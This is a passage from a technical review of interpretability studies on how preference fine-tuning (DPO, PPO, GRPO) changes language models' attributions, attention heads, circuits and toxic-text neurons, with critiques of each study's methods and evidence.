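In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) apply a version of integrated gradients to preference fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles that had a clear positive or negative tone. A classifier scored the sentiment of the summaries, and the main measure is the variance of these scores across the dataset. Low variance suggests the summaries have drifted towards a neutral tone. The variance was 0.210 after SFT, and the table gives its value after preference fine-tuning at three settings of $\beta$.

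| Method | Lowest $\beta$ | Middle $\beta$ | Highest $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.168 ($\beta = 0.1$) | 0.152 ($\beta = 0.2$) | 0.141 ($\beta = 0.5$) |
| PPO | 0.184 ($\beta = 0.05$) | 0.121 ($\beta = 0.1$) | 0.073 ($\beta = 0.2$) |

Variance fell under both methods, and the summaries' overlap with reference summaries rose slightly. Three annotators who read 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF versions more neutral, rating them 2.1 on average, against 3.4 for the SFT versions. The effect on outputs is reasonably clear, at least for summarisation.

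The attribution result is much weaker. Krasitskii and colleagues split the PPO training signal into the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's clipping term, which limits the size of each update. They scored how much each part raised or lowered the probability of emotional words. They report that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on these words and call it the main cause of the drift.

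The positive and negative shares for each part add up to 1: 0.18 and 0.82 for the KL penalty, 0.42 and 0.58 for the reward, and 0.25 and 0.75 for clipping. So 82% of the penalty's own attribution is negative, but we can't infer from this how much of the total suppression the penalty caused. If the reward's total attribution were ten times the penalty's, the reward would contribute 5.8 units of suppression for every 0.82 from the penalty.

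The formula behind the scores is also doubtful. It follows a path from the old weights to the new ones but takes the gradient with respect to a token's log-probability. Completeness is guaranteed only when the path and the gradient use the same variable, so it isn't guaranteed here.

It is also strange that a stronger penalty made the summaries more neutral. Increasing the penalty weight $\beta$ moves the ideal model closer to the SFT model, whose summaries had the most varied sentiment. The variance in sentiment should therefore have moved back towards 0.210, but under PPO it fell to 0.073. Weakening the penalty by 30% on emotional words raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158. This result is better evidence than the attribution scores that the penalty mattered in these runs, but it doesn't explain why a stronger penalty reduced the variance.

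None of this measures which input words the model's output depends on. Krasitskii and colleagues say that they attribute weight updates to parts of the training objective, rather than predictions to input features. A tuned model might depend less on the angry words in a Reddit post, or it might depend on them as much as before but report them in milder words. Applying ordinary integrated gradients to the words of the post, with the same summary for the SFT and tuned models, would help distinguish these two cases. The decomposition also covers only PPO, because DPO has no separate reward, penalty or clipping term, which leaves only the change in output for DPO.

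### The same errors at successive checkpoints

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better test for input tokens in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They scored the same text at successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, starting from instructions that the model failed to follow early in SFT. For each failure, they found the first wrong token and a correct alternative, then asked which parts of the text made the model favour one over the other.

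One of their examples asks a different model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", the model gives a comma a higher probability than "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should count against the comma, but it barely does in this model, while it clearly does in the 4-billion-parameter version.

The scoring method, AttnLRP, starts with the gap between the two tokens' output scores and works backward through the layers, dividing the gap among each layer's inputs until it reaches the prompt. A positive score means a token supports the error, and a negative score means it supports the correction. In a separate check, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to stop a model from preferring the error, which suggests that the scores reflect real dependence.

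In Olmo 3, the largest changes came during SFT, especially between steps 1,000 and 2,000. DPO then pushed the scores for the instruction, the rest of the query and the answer so far further towards the correction. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, added little.

Since the text and the pair of candidate tokens stay fixed, the changes must come from the weights. The comparison includes the last SFT checkpoint, so it separates the effect of DPO from that of SFT. But it covers only one DPO run, on errors that SFT had already had many steps to correct. The scores also moved in the same direction in all three parts of the text. Tan and colleagues interpret the broader pattern as growing attention to what the task requires, but scores that divide up the gap between two tokens tend to shift when that gap shrinks. An increase in the instruction's influence relative to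 the other parts would be clearer evidence that the model had changed what it uses.

### Scoring internal connections

Token scores don't show how information reaches the output. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any later component is a sum of earlier outputs. Researchers can therefore treat each pair of components as connected by an edge, and change what one component receives from another without changing what the rest receive.

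Activation patching uses two prompts to measure how much a model's output depends on an internal connection, or edge. "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet" by "is". Researchers run the model on the first prompt, replace the signal along one edge with the signal from the second, and measure how much the model's preference for "are" falls. Testing every edge this way takes a lot of compute, since even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 edges.

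Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) describe in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates every effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and altered prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the original prompt.

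This is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from $z_u$ to $z_u'$. The error can be large. When Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of real patching on a task of completing the documentation of Python functions, $R^2$ was only 0.27, and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. The estimates can still be useful for ranking edges, even when their sizes are wrong. On two of three tasks, ranking edges this way recovered previously identified circuits (the sets of edges that carry out a task) better than the rival automated methods did.

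*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) improves the estimate by averaging the gradient over five blends of the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. It tests a circuit by corrupting every edge outside it and checking whether the model still behaves the same. The new version did at least as well as the original on six tasks, and often better. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses the same variant.

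Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit could share most of its components with a known one and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. Studies that compare knowledge-conflict circuits by counting shared edges therefore also need to check whether those circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Even exact patching can mislead when it tests edges one at a time. If two heads supply the same name, removing only one may have no effect because the other still supplies it.

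### Connections before and after reinforcement learning and DPO

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) applied edge attribution patching to four pairs of roughly 7-billion-parameter models. Each pair is a model after SFT and the same model after further training on mathematics. The further training used GRPO for two pairs, PPO for one and DPO for one. GRPO is a relative of PPO that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score better than the others.

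They treated whole attention layers and MLPs as components and estimated the effect of setting each edge to zero. The score for each edge is $-\langle \nabla_H L, O \rangle$, where $O$ is the signal along the edge and $H$ is the input it feeds into. The loss $L$ is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the opening part of its own solution.

Three measures summarise the scores. Activation intensity is their average absolute size. Information complexity is the entropy of a histogram of those sizes, which is higher when the sizes are spread more evenly across the bins. Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme edges stand out from the rest, and is zero for a normal distribution. The table gives the values on the MATH dataset before and after training, using the first tenth of an average solution.

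| Models | Added training | Intensity (× 10⁻⁴) | Complexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 11.0 → 13.1 | 0.172 → 0.247 | 357 → 223 |
| Mistral | PPO | 6.76 → 7.71 | 0.141 → 0.209 | 451 → 307 |
| Distilled-Qwen | GRPO | 4.51 → 5.59 | 0.111 → 0.196 | 1,270 → 920 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 6.95 → 6.90 | 0.160 → 0.134 | 544 → 483 |

GRPO and PPO raised intensity by 14% to 24% here, while DPO never changed it by more than 5% across three datasets and several cut-off lengths. Complexity rose after DPO on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and mostly fell on the other two datasets. Kurtosis fell in every case, by 9% to 18%.

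Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the source of the training responses. In their view, PPO and GRPO strengthen connections that SFT left little used because both methods keep sampling new solutions from the current model. DPO learns from a more static collection of pairs, so it would be less likely to strengthen those connections.

The contrast is less clear than it looks in the table. On the College Math dataset, GRPO changed DeepSeek-Math's intensity by between −6% and +2%, depending on the cut-off, which is no stronger or more consistent than DPO's effect on Qwen2.5. DPO appears in only one pair, and none of the other methods was used to train Qwen2.5. That model might have responded just as weakly to GRPO. The DPO run was also iterative, with new training pairs at intervals, so it's a poor example of learning from a fixed dataset.

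The accuracy figures don't fit the explanation well either. DPO raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on MATH by 6.9 points, about as much as GRPO raised that of DeepSeek-Math (6.4) and Distilled-Qwen (7.0). Weak training therefore can't account for the small internal change, and a model can evidently improve this much without a rise in intensity. On GSM8K, complexity rose at every cut-off, although Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 92.0%.

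Each model also processes its own solution, so a difference in scores may reflect different text as well as different weights. This also makes intensity depend on the model's confidence in its text. The gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen token's output score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts this from 0.1 to 0.01, and every edge score for that token shrinks by roughly the same factor if little else changes. If solutions tend to open with stock phrases, which the model would predict with high confidence, this may be why Mistral's intensity before PPO was about 700 times lower for the first 3% of a MATH solution than for the first 10%. Greater confidence would lower intensity, so it can't by itself explain the rise after GRPO and PPO, but it could hide a change after DPO.

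Kurtosis is safer in this respect because multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change it. Complexity is harder to interpret. Values this low mean that nearly all the edges fall into a single histogram bin. With two occupied bins, moving from a 98–2 split to a 95–5 split would double complexity from about 0.1 to 0.2. If the bins extend to the largest score, weakening one extreme edge could cause that doubling even if no new pathway came into use.

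Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, with solutions of similar length. This makes the texts more comparable, but it excludes questions the model answered correctly only after training, where a change in the computation might matter most. Their scores also approximate the effect of setting a signal to zero, which Hanna and colleagues note can push a model outside its normal range of activations. Zhang and colleagues also use the sizes of the estimates, which were the unreliable part in Syed and colleagues' test.

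To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures, which set how random the sampled solutions are. At 0.6, intensity and complexity rose more in the middle of training than at 1.0, and accuracy reached 51.2%. At 1.0, accuracy levelled off around 36.5%. They take this as evidence that the internal changes cause the improvement, but temperature affects everything the model learns. A run that learns less would probably also change less internally, whether or not those changes cause the improvement. The experiment did not include a DPO run.

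### What a controlled comparison would need

A fair test of DPO against PPO or GRPO would start every run from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same prompts and the same standard for a good answer. Plain SFT on the preferred responses would again serve as a control. Several random seeds per method would show how much runs of the same method differ. Comparing checkpoints that have moved equally far from the start, measured by KL divergence or accuracy, would also help separate the effect of the method from the effect of longer training.

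All the models should then process the same text. A solution from the DPO model will be more familiar to that model than to the others, and the same problem arises with any other model's solution, so the researchers could collect solutions from every model and score every model on all of them. If the scores vary with the text but not with the model being scored, the models mainly write differently. If the scores differ between models on the same text, training has changed how the model processes it.

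The scores should be computed for a fixed choice, such as the log-odds of two candidate answers, using pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact. For the Bobby Moore question, that would mean changing the name in the passage and tracing which edges carry the change to the answer. Scoring each token position separately would show whether those edges start at the name or at a later token whose representation already contains information about it. Actually patching the highest-scoring edges would then check the estimates.

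## Interventions on attention heads and layers

An attribution score estimates what would happen if part of a model changed. Intervening means making that change and measuring the result, which gives stronger evidence about causes. Suppose one attention head attends strongly to "Komšić" whenever the model answers "Komšić". The head may supply the name, or it may attend to the name because earlier layers have already determined the answer. Observing this pattern more often wouldn't show which explanation is right. Researchers can test this by removing the head's output, which leaves the earlier layers' computation unchanged. If the answer changes, it depended on that output.

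### Ablation, patching and knockout

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Activation patching replaces it with the same component's output on another prompt or in another model. Attention knockout stops a head from attending to chosen tokens by setting those attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. Knockout is the most directly relevant of the three to what a model attends to, because it blocks attention between particular positions while the head still attends to others.

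All of these interventions can put a model into internal states that never occurred in training. Later layers were trained on a residual stream that contains each component's usual output. Replacing that output with zeros may change the answer because those layers malfunction, rather than because the answer depended on the missing information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and corruption method can lead to different conclusions about which components matter. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions cause abnormal behaviour, and recommends corrupting the prompt by swapping a word for a similar one.

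Another weakness of removing components is that the rest of the model can compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and found that later components partly made up for the loss. The compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Some of it came from the normalisation step before the output, which rescales what remains in the residual stream. Some came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less once the head is gone.

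Backup components complicate comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of "Komšić", and later heads restore 0.5 points when it is ablated. The measured effect is 1.5 points. If tuning strengthens the later heads so that they restore 1.5 points, the measured effect falls to 0.5, although the ablated head still adds 2 when it is present. A change in the ablation effect shows that the model depends on the head more or less than before, but the cause may lie in other components.

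### Gating or rewiring

When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, a few attention heads strongly influence which answer it gives. Pandere and colleagues studied what happens to these heads when a base model becomes an instruct model. They call the change rewiring if different heads become important, and gating if the same heads remain important but have more or less influence than before.

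They measured behaviour with the contextual reliance rate, the share of prompts on which a model follows the false fact in the prompt. In the terse version, the prompt states that Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball, then repeats the sentence and stops before the last word. In the coherent version, a short passage adds that he joined the NBA and is celebrated for his play on the court. The last column of the table shows how the rate on terse prompts changed when the researchers took five heads that favour the prompt's answer and replaced their outputs with their average outputs.

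| Model | Follows terse falsehood | Follows coherent passage | Change in terse rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 67.5% | 98.3% | −31 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B instruct | 26.3% | 95.4% | −10 points |
| Qwen-2.5-3B base | 64.5% | 100.0% | −41 points |
| Qwen-2.5-3B instruct | 22.0% | 87.8% | −12 points |
| Gemma-3-4B base | 87.0% | 99.7% | −83 points |
| Gemma-3-4B instruct | 36.9% | 99.2% | −34 points |

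Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to adopt unsupported contradictions but does not stop them from adopting a well-written falsehood. However, a model can complete the terse prompt by plain copying, because the second sentence repeats the first word for word. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a weaker habit of continuing repetitions. Another small part arises because the instruct models more often gave neither the prompt's answer nor the memorised one. Gemma's instruct model did this on 48 of 870 prompts, and its base model on none.

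For each base model and its instruct version, the researchers listed the ten heads that most favour the prompt's answer (context heads) and the ten that most favour the remembered answer (memory heads). They measured the overlap between the base and instruct lists by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of ten that share eight heads contain twelve different heads, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Averaged over both types of head, the overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. Random lists would hardly overlap. The researchers also ranked the connections between components with a form of edge attribution patching. The top 50 connections overlapped less than the heads did, at 0.61 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.54 for Gemma.

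### How the thresholds decide the verdict

Pandere and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance, counting overlap above 0.6 as high and below 0.3 as low. They call a change gating when overlap between heads is high and behaviour changes greatly. Overlap between connections determines only the type of gating. They therefore classify Llama as "strict gating", and Qwen and Gemma as gating with an ambiguous change in wiring.

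Some of these labels depend on a single head or connection. Qwen's 0.60 is the average for two pairs of lists, one sharing eight context heads and the other sharing seven memory heads. One fewer shared head in either pair would put the average below the threshold. Llama's two lists of 50 connections share 38, and sharing 37 would lower the overlap from 0.61 to 0.59, also below the threshold. The overlap also depends on the length of the lists. All three families score 0.67 on their top ten connections but between 0.35 and 0.47 on their top thousand. The closest cases could easily have been labeled ambiguous, but none of the head overlaps is near the threshold for rewiring.

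A more basic limitation is that the rule depends only on which heads matter. A base model and an instruct model with no important connections in common would still count as a case of gating if the same heads mattered in both. A head that attends to entirely different tokens after tuning would also count as the same head. High overlap in heads is therefore weak evidence that attention patterns stayed the same.

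The study also measures each head's role with an index,

$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|},$$

where $c$ is how strongly the head pushes towards the prompt's answer and $m$ is how strongly it pushes towards the remembered one. The index runs from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head. Only two or three heads per family changed sides, and the average moved by less than 0.05. This shows that heads mostly kept their roles, but the index can't detect a change in strength. A pure memory head that doubles its output still scores −1. The claim that tuning reweighted the heads thus rests mainly on inference from stable heads and changed behaviour. MLPs might have contributed to the change as well, and the head scores don't cover them.

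The ablations give firmer evidence that these heads matter in both versions. Pandere and colleagues ran 36 tests across all six models, in which they amplified, averaged or zeroed either five context heads or five memory heads. The contextual reliance rate moved in the predicted direction every time. The tests are not independent, because many of them alter the same heads in different ways. However, altering random sets of five heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average. The rate dropped less in the instruct models, but this overstates the difference because those models rarely followed the terse falsehood to begin with. Relative to the starting rate, ablating the context heads removed 46% of context-following in the Llama base model and 38% in its instruct version. The figures were 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 95% and 92% for Gemma.

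Even so, finding that a head matters before and after tuning doesn't show that a change in that head caused the new behaviour. One could test this by copying the heads' outputs from the instruct model into the base model and checking whether the base model starts to reject terse falsehoods. Pandere and colleagues leave this kind of patching between models to future work.

### What these overlaps say about preference fine-tuning

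The stage confound affects both the head overlaps and the drop in context-following, but the overlaps are somewhat more informative. If most of the important heads survived both stages, neither stage can have replaced many of them unless the other restored them. But the connections that changed in Qwen and Gemma could have changed at either stage.

Different training stages can affect heads quite differently. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that SFT on reasoning traces made many additional heads in the middle and later layers important, and that most of them were still important at the final checkpoint. Removing about ten of these heads sharply lowered every benchmark score, often to nearly zero. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with GRPO instead, the number of newly important heads rose and fell with the accuracy reward. Someone comparing a base model with a finished reasoning model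 could easily credit reinforcement learning with heads that became important during SFT.

Overlap scores should also be compared with the variation between training runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, trained Qwen3-1.7B several times with the same recipe but different random seeds. For each run, they recorded which internal features tended to be active together, then measured the distance between runs as 1 minus the overlap of their strongest links. Two SFT runs were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half the distance between the base model and an SFT run (0.057 to 0.061). After 29 steps of DPO, models were 0.032 to 0.036 from the base model, barely more than the 0.030 to 0.033 between two DPO runs.

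These figures are for features, not attention heads, but the same problem could affect lists of heads. If two instruct models trained with the same recipe shared only 80% of their top heads, an 80% overlap with the base model would be weak evidence of a systematic effect of training. Pandere and colleagues couldn't measure this variation because they used released models, with only one instruct version per family.

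### Copying components between models

Researchers have used patching between models to locate improvements in entity tracking, the ability to remember which properties belong to which objects. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B descriptions of what seven boxes contained, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what was in one of them. They found 72 attention heads that together matched the full model's accuracy of 66% when the outputs of all other heads were replaced by averages.

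Some of these heads collect information at the box labels, and others find the position of the right object and carry that position to the last token. A final group uses the position to attend to the object and copies its name into the output. Prakash and colleagues tested for these roles by patching between prompts that would give different answers depending on whether a head carried the object, the box label or the position. The patching didn't reveal what the first group does, so the researchers inferred its role from where those heads attend.

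On their own, the same 72 heads recovered most of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model. In Vicuna, an SFT chat model, they reached 65% accuracy, compared with 67% for the full model. In two models trained on arithmetic, they reached 72% and 73%, compared with 82% for the full models. When the researchers repeated their search in the arithmetic models, they found about 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. By Pandere and colleagues' measure, the overlap is only about 72/175, or 0.41, which would be ambiguous under their thresholds. Prakash and colleagues instead describe the change as an enhancement of the existing mechanism, because the additional heads perform the same functions as the original ones.

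They then copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the final group of heads raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. But those outputs already reflect everything the earlier layers of the fine-tuned model did, so the improvement may have begun in those layers. Copying the outputs of the heads that carry the position also helped considerably. This result is more informative because Llama's own final heads could evidently use the better position signal to find the right object. Fine-tuning can therefore change where heads attend without changing their function, so gating and a change in attention are compatible. However, none of the three models went through preference fine-tuning.

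A similar experiment traced the effect of reinforcement learning to heads that read a few specific tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. For a direct answer, the prompt ends with four tokens that mark an empty reasoning section. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three of these models with GRPO in direct mode. The reward was +1 for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem and −1 for an incorrect one, so the training did not use human preferences. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, while the original model scored 74% when it reasoned before answering.

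Zhu and colleagues suspected that training had partly switched thinking mode back on. They placed the model's average internal state on a scale where 0 is the original model's direct mode and 1 is its thinking mode. Cutting off all attention to the empty block moved the original 8-billion-parameter model from 0 to 1.11. Cutting it off only in the 5% of heads that attended most to the block moved the model to 0.78, compared with 0.03 for a random 5% of heads. A small set of heads therefore keeps the model in direct mode by attending to the empty block.

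Training appears to act through the same heads. Zhu and colleagues reproduced 44% of the shift that training had caused on this scale by copying the output of a single head from the trained model into the original. In the original model, that head gives about a quarter of its attention to the empty block. Training could have changed the head's output by making it attend less to the block or by changing what it outputs when it attends there. Zhu and colleagues report attention to the block only for the original model, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

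The single-head results concern internal states on fixed text. To link the shift to accuracy, Zhu and colleagues found eight directions in the residual stream of each layer that separate the two modes. Resetting the trained model's activity along those directions to the original model's values removed 75% of the accuracy gain, while resetting eight random directions removed none. Giving the original model the trained model's values along the eight directions produced half of the gain. Much of the gain therefore came from access to an ability the model already had, and that access depended on how the model responded to four tokens in its prompt. No one has tested whether a reward based on preferences would act through the same heads.

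### Checkpoints on either side of DPO

Two studies intervene on open models at successive stages of training, so they can separate the effects of SFT from those of DPO. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) examined attention heads that carry information about an instruction, such as a request to name a country's capital. They recorded each head's average output when the instruction was present, then inserted that output while the model processed a prompt with uninformative text in place of the instruction. They kept the 20 heads that most raised the probability of the right answer and summed their average outputs to form a "function vector". Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without an instruction.

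In OLMo 2, the vectors worked better after SFT and better still after DPO, while the final reinforcement learning stage had little effect. DPO thus seems to have strengthened the signal that instructions produce, or the model's response to it. The procedure doesn't show which changed, because it selects heads separately for each model and tests the vector in that same model. Vectors from post-trained models also worked well in three base models, though not in the Llama 3.2 base models. Those three could evidently already act on such a signal, even where the instruction itself produced a weaker one.

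*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested more directly how much models depend on particular pieces of text. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct models had to add numbers of up to six digits and write out their working. Dalton gave the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints the same written solutions, blocked all attention to one step at a time, and measured how much the predictions for later steps and the answer changed. Blocking steps that used a carry had a larger effect on the DPO and final checkpoints than on the SFT checkpoint. Blocking formatting or repetitions of the problem had little effect on any checkpoint.

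Because the text is the same for every checkpoint, this is fairly good evidence that the model came to depend more on its written working during the DPO stage. But this didn't make the working more useful. On problems where the DPO model completed both kinds of response, it scored 80.8% with working and 83.3% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The final checkpoint scored 93.1% with working and 86.9% without.

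The increase may also not be specific to carries. Dalton measured the change in predictions with KL divergence, which can grow when a model becomes more confident, even if it uses the text in the same way. In subtraction, the DPO and final checkpoints were more sensitive to written steps in general, and the steps that involve borrowing stood out less. The training data also changed between stages, so the comparison can't show that the DPO objective itself caused the effect.

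Written working also contains redundant information. When Dalton let the models continue the solution themselves, blocking the step that applied a carry disrupted the answer no more than blocking a random step. The previous step usually stated the same carry. Blocking both steps disrupted the final checkpoint's answers significantly more than blocking a random pair, although it also disturbed other digits. For the SFT checkpoint, the difference was within the margin of error.

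### Layer effects before and after Context-DPO

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues call the result of their layer-by-layer ablations, run on Llama-3-8B before and after Context-DPO, a residual competition map. For each question, they compared the passage's answer, $y^+$, with the remembered answer, $y^-$, using the score

$$C = s(y^+) - s(y^-).$$

Here $s(y)$ is the average margin by which the tokens of answer $y$ score above their highest-scoring alternatives. A layer's effect is $C$ in the normal model minus $C$ with that layer's output set to zero. The effect is positive if the layer moves the model toward the passage's answer and negative if it moves the model away from that answer.

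On 283 of the 300 questions, at least one layer raised the score by more than 0.5 and another lowered it by more than 0.5. This could happen even when the model gave the passage's answer. For example, when asked who owns Arsenal football club and given a passage naming the company Kering, the model answered "Kering". Layer 30 shifted the score toward that answer by 1.8 points, while layer 1 shifted it away from that answer by 6.8. The layer 1 figure should be read with caution, because removing such an early layer disturbs the input to almost every later one.

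DPO changed the layer effects by an average of 1.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). This average uses the absolute change for each question and layer, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. The average effect changed sign in 8 layers. Although DPO improved the model's behaviour, 11 layers still opposed the passage's answer after training, and the confidence interval excluded zero for 8 of those 11.

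The size of the changes and the number of sign reversals each have a weakness as evidence. If training multiplied all the model's output scores by 1.5, every effect would grow by half without any change in how the layers work together. Such scaling couldn't reverse a sign, but a layer with an average effect near zero can change sign after a small shift. Layer 14 averaged only +0.07, although it raised the score by more than 0.5 on 40% of questions and lowered it by more than 0.5 on 29%. Together, the two figures suggest that DPO did more than rescale the existing effects. A second DPO run would show how much of the pattern is reproducible.

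Zhang and colleagues label the starting model "SFT", but it is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained with preference fine-tuning. Their comparison separates the effect of Context-DPO from the effects of earlier training stages, but it doesn't show what a first round of preference fine-tuning does to a model that has only been through SFT.

The maps also don't show whether attention moved, because ablating a layer removes both its attention weights and the vectors its heads read. Suppose a head's effect on the score doubles after DPO. The head may attend twice as much to "Komšić", it may write a vector twice as large when it reads the name, or later layers may respond twice as strongly to the same vector. Zeroing the head's output gives the same result in all three cases. Copying only the tuned model's attention weights into the original model, and then only its value vectors,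 would help distinguish these cases.

Reducing the influence of a single head can change an answer. In the starting model, head 5 of layer 17 tended to push answers away from the passage. When a passage named Tim Story as the director of the 2001 film *Planet of the Apes*, the model answered that the director was Tim Burton. With that head set to zero, it answered "Tim Story". Zhang and colleagues selected ten such reversals from 866 questions after reading the responses, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

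### Reproducing the behaviour with frozen weights

Zhang and colleagues also used the maps to build a small controller that changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay frozen. For the passage questions, they chose four supporting heads and four opposing heads, and learned a fixed vector to add to the output of each. They trained these vectors, which contain 1,024 numbers in total, on 240 preference pairs with a loss similar to DPO's. The controller acted either at every position or only on the prompt.

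| Version | Llama-3-8B: answer appears | Llama-3-8B: exact answer | Qwen2-7B: answer appears | Qwen2-7B: exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 3.7% | 39.3% | 0.2% |
| After DPO | 88.9% | 44.0% | 79.3% | 3.9% |
| Controller at every position | 81.9% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 16.3% |
| Controller on the prompt only | 82.5% | 64.7% | 66.8% | 25.0% |

The controller matched or beat DPO on some measures and fell short on others. The "answer appears" columns count any response that mentions the passage's answer, even one that denies it. The "exact answer" columns count only responses that contain nothing else, so they partly measure brevity. On summaries of Reddit posts, a larger controller with up to 16,384 numbers came close to DPO. A judge model chose GPT-J's summaries over human-written ones 44.4% of the time before any preference training, 62.1% after DPO and 61.7% with the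 controller. The DPO models were existing releases trained on different data, so these comparisons don't show which method learns more from the same pairs.

The choice of heads affected how often the model gave the passage's answer. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, it did so 62% to 66% of the time with controllers on three random sets of heads, 79% with heads chosen from the map, and 86% with heads chosen by training a classifier on their outputs. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, heads chosen from the map gave the best result.

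These results suggest that the starting models could already produce much of the preferred behaviour. They don't establish that DPO produces it in the same way as the controller, because different internal changes can lead to similar answers. They also leave open whether the controller changes what the model attends to. Adding a fixed vector to a head's output doesn't alter the attention weights that produced that output, but it changes the residual stream from which later heads compute their queries and keys. When the controller acts only on the prompt, it can influence tokens after the first only through their attention to the altered prompt or through the text already written.

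## How DPO reduces toxic text: a neuron-level case

Researchers have traced one effect of DPO, a reduction in toxic text such as insults and swearing, to individual MLP neurons, which are finer units than whole layers or attention heads. They first concluded that DPO learns to avoid activating a small set of toxic neurons, but later work found that those neurons account for only a minor part of the reduction.

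### What an MLP neuron writes

Each MLP neuron has two vectors of weights. The key vector determines what the neuron responds to, and the value vector is what it adds to the residual stream. (These are separate from the keys and values in an attention head.) Given a residual stream $x$, the whole MLP adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value vectors of neuron $i$. The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers close to zero. The result, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation. It depends on the text, while $v_i$ is the same for every prompt.

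The dot product of a value vector with a token's vector measures how strongly the neuron promotes that token. If the product is 2 for a swear word and 0 for "cow", an activation of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the swear word over "cow" by $e^{0.5 \times 2}$, or about 2.7. This covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

### Toxic vectors and a learned offset

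In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic comments from the residual stream in the last layer. The probe's weights form a vector pointing in a "toxic" direction.

The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, but always answering "non-toxic" would probably have been right about 90% of the time. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained a similar probe on comments from the same source, and about 90% of those comments were non-toxic. An intervention provides better evidence. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from the last layer's residual stream, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts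 that tend to elicit toxic text.

They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The tokens these vectors promote support the label "toxic". One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

Each DPO training pair contained two GPT-2 continuations of the same Wikipedia sentence. The preferred continuation was the model's ordinary output, and the rejected one came from steering the model towards the probe's toxic direction. Training on these pairs lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 and made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

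This DPO run started from a base model, so it avoids the stage confound. However, no person compared the continuations, and the same probe was used to shape the rejected text and identify the toxic neurons. DPO's effect may therefore match the probe's direction more closely than it would if the preference labels came from people.

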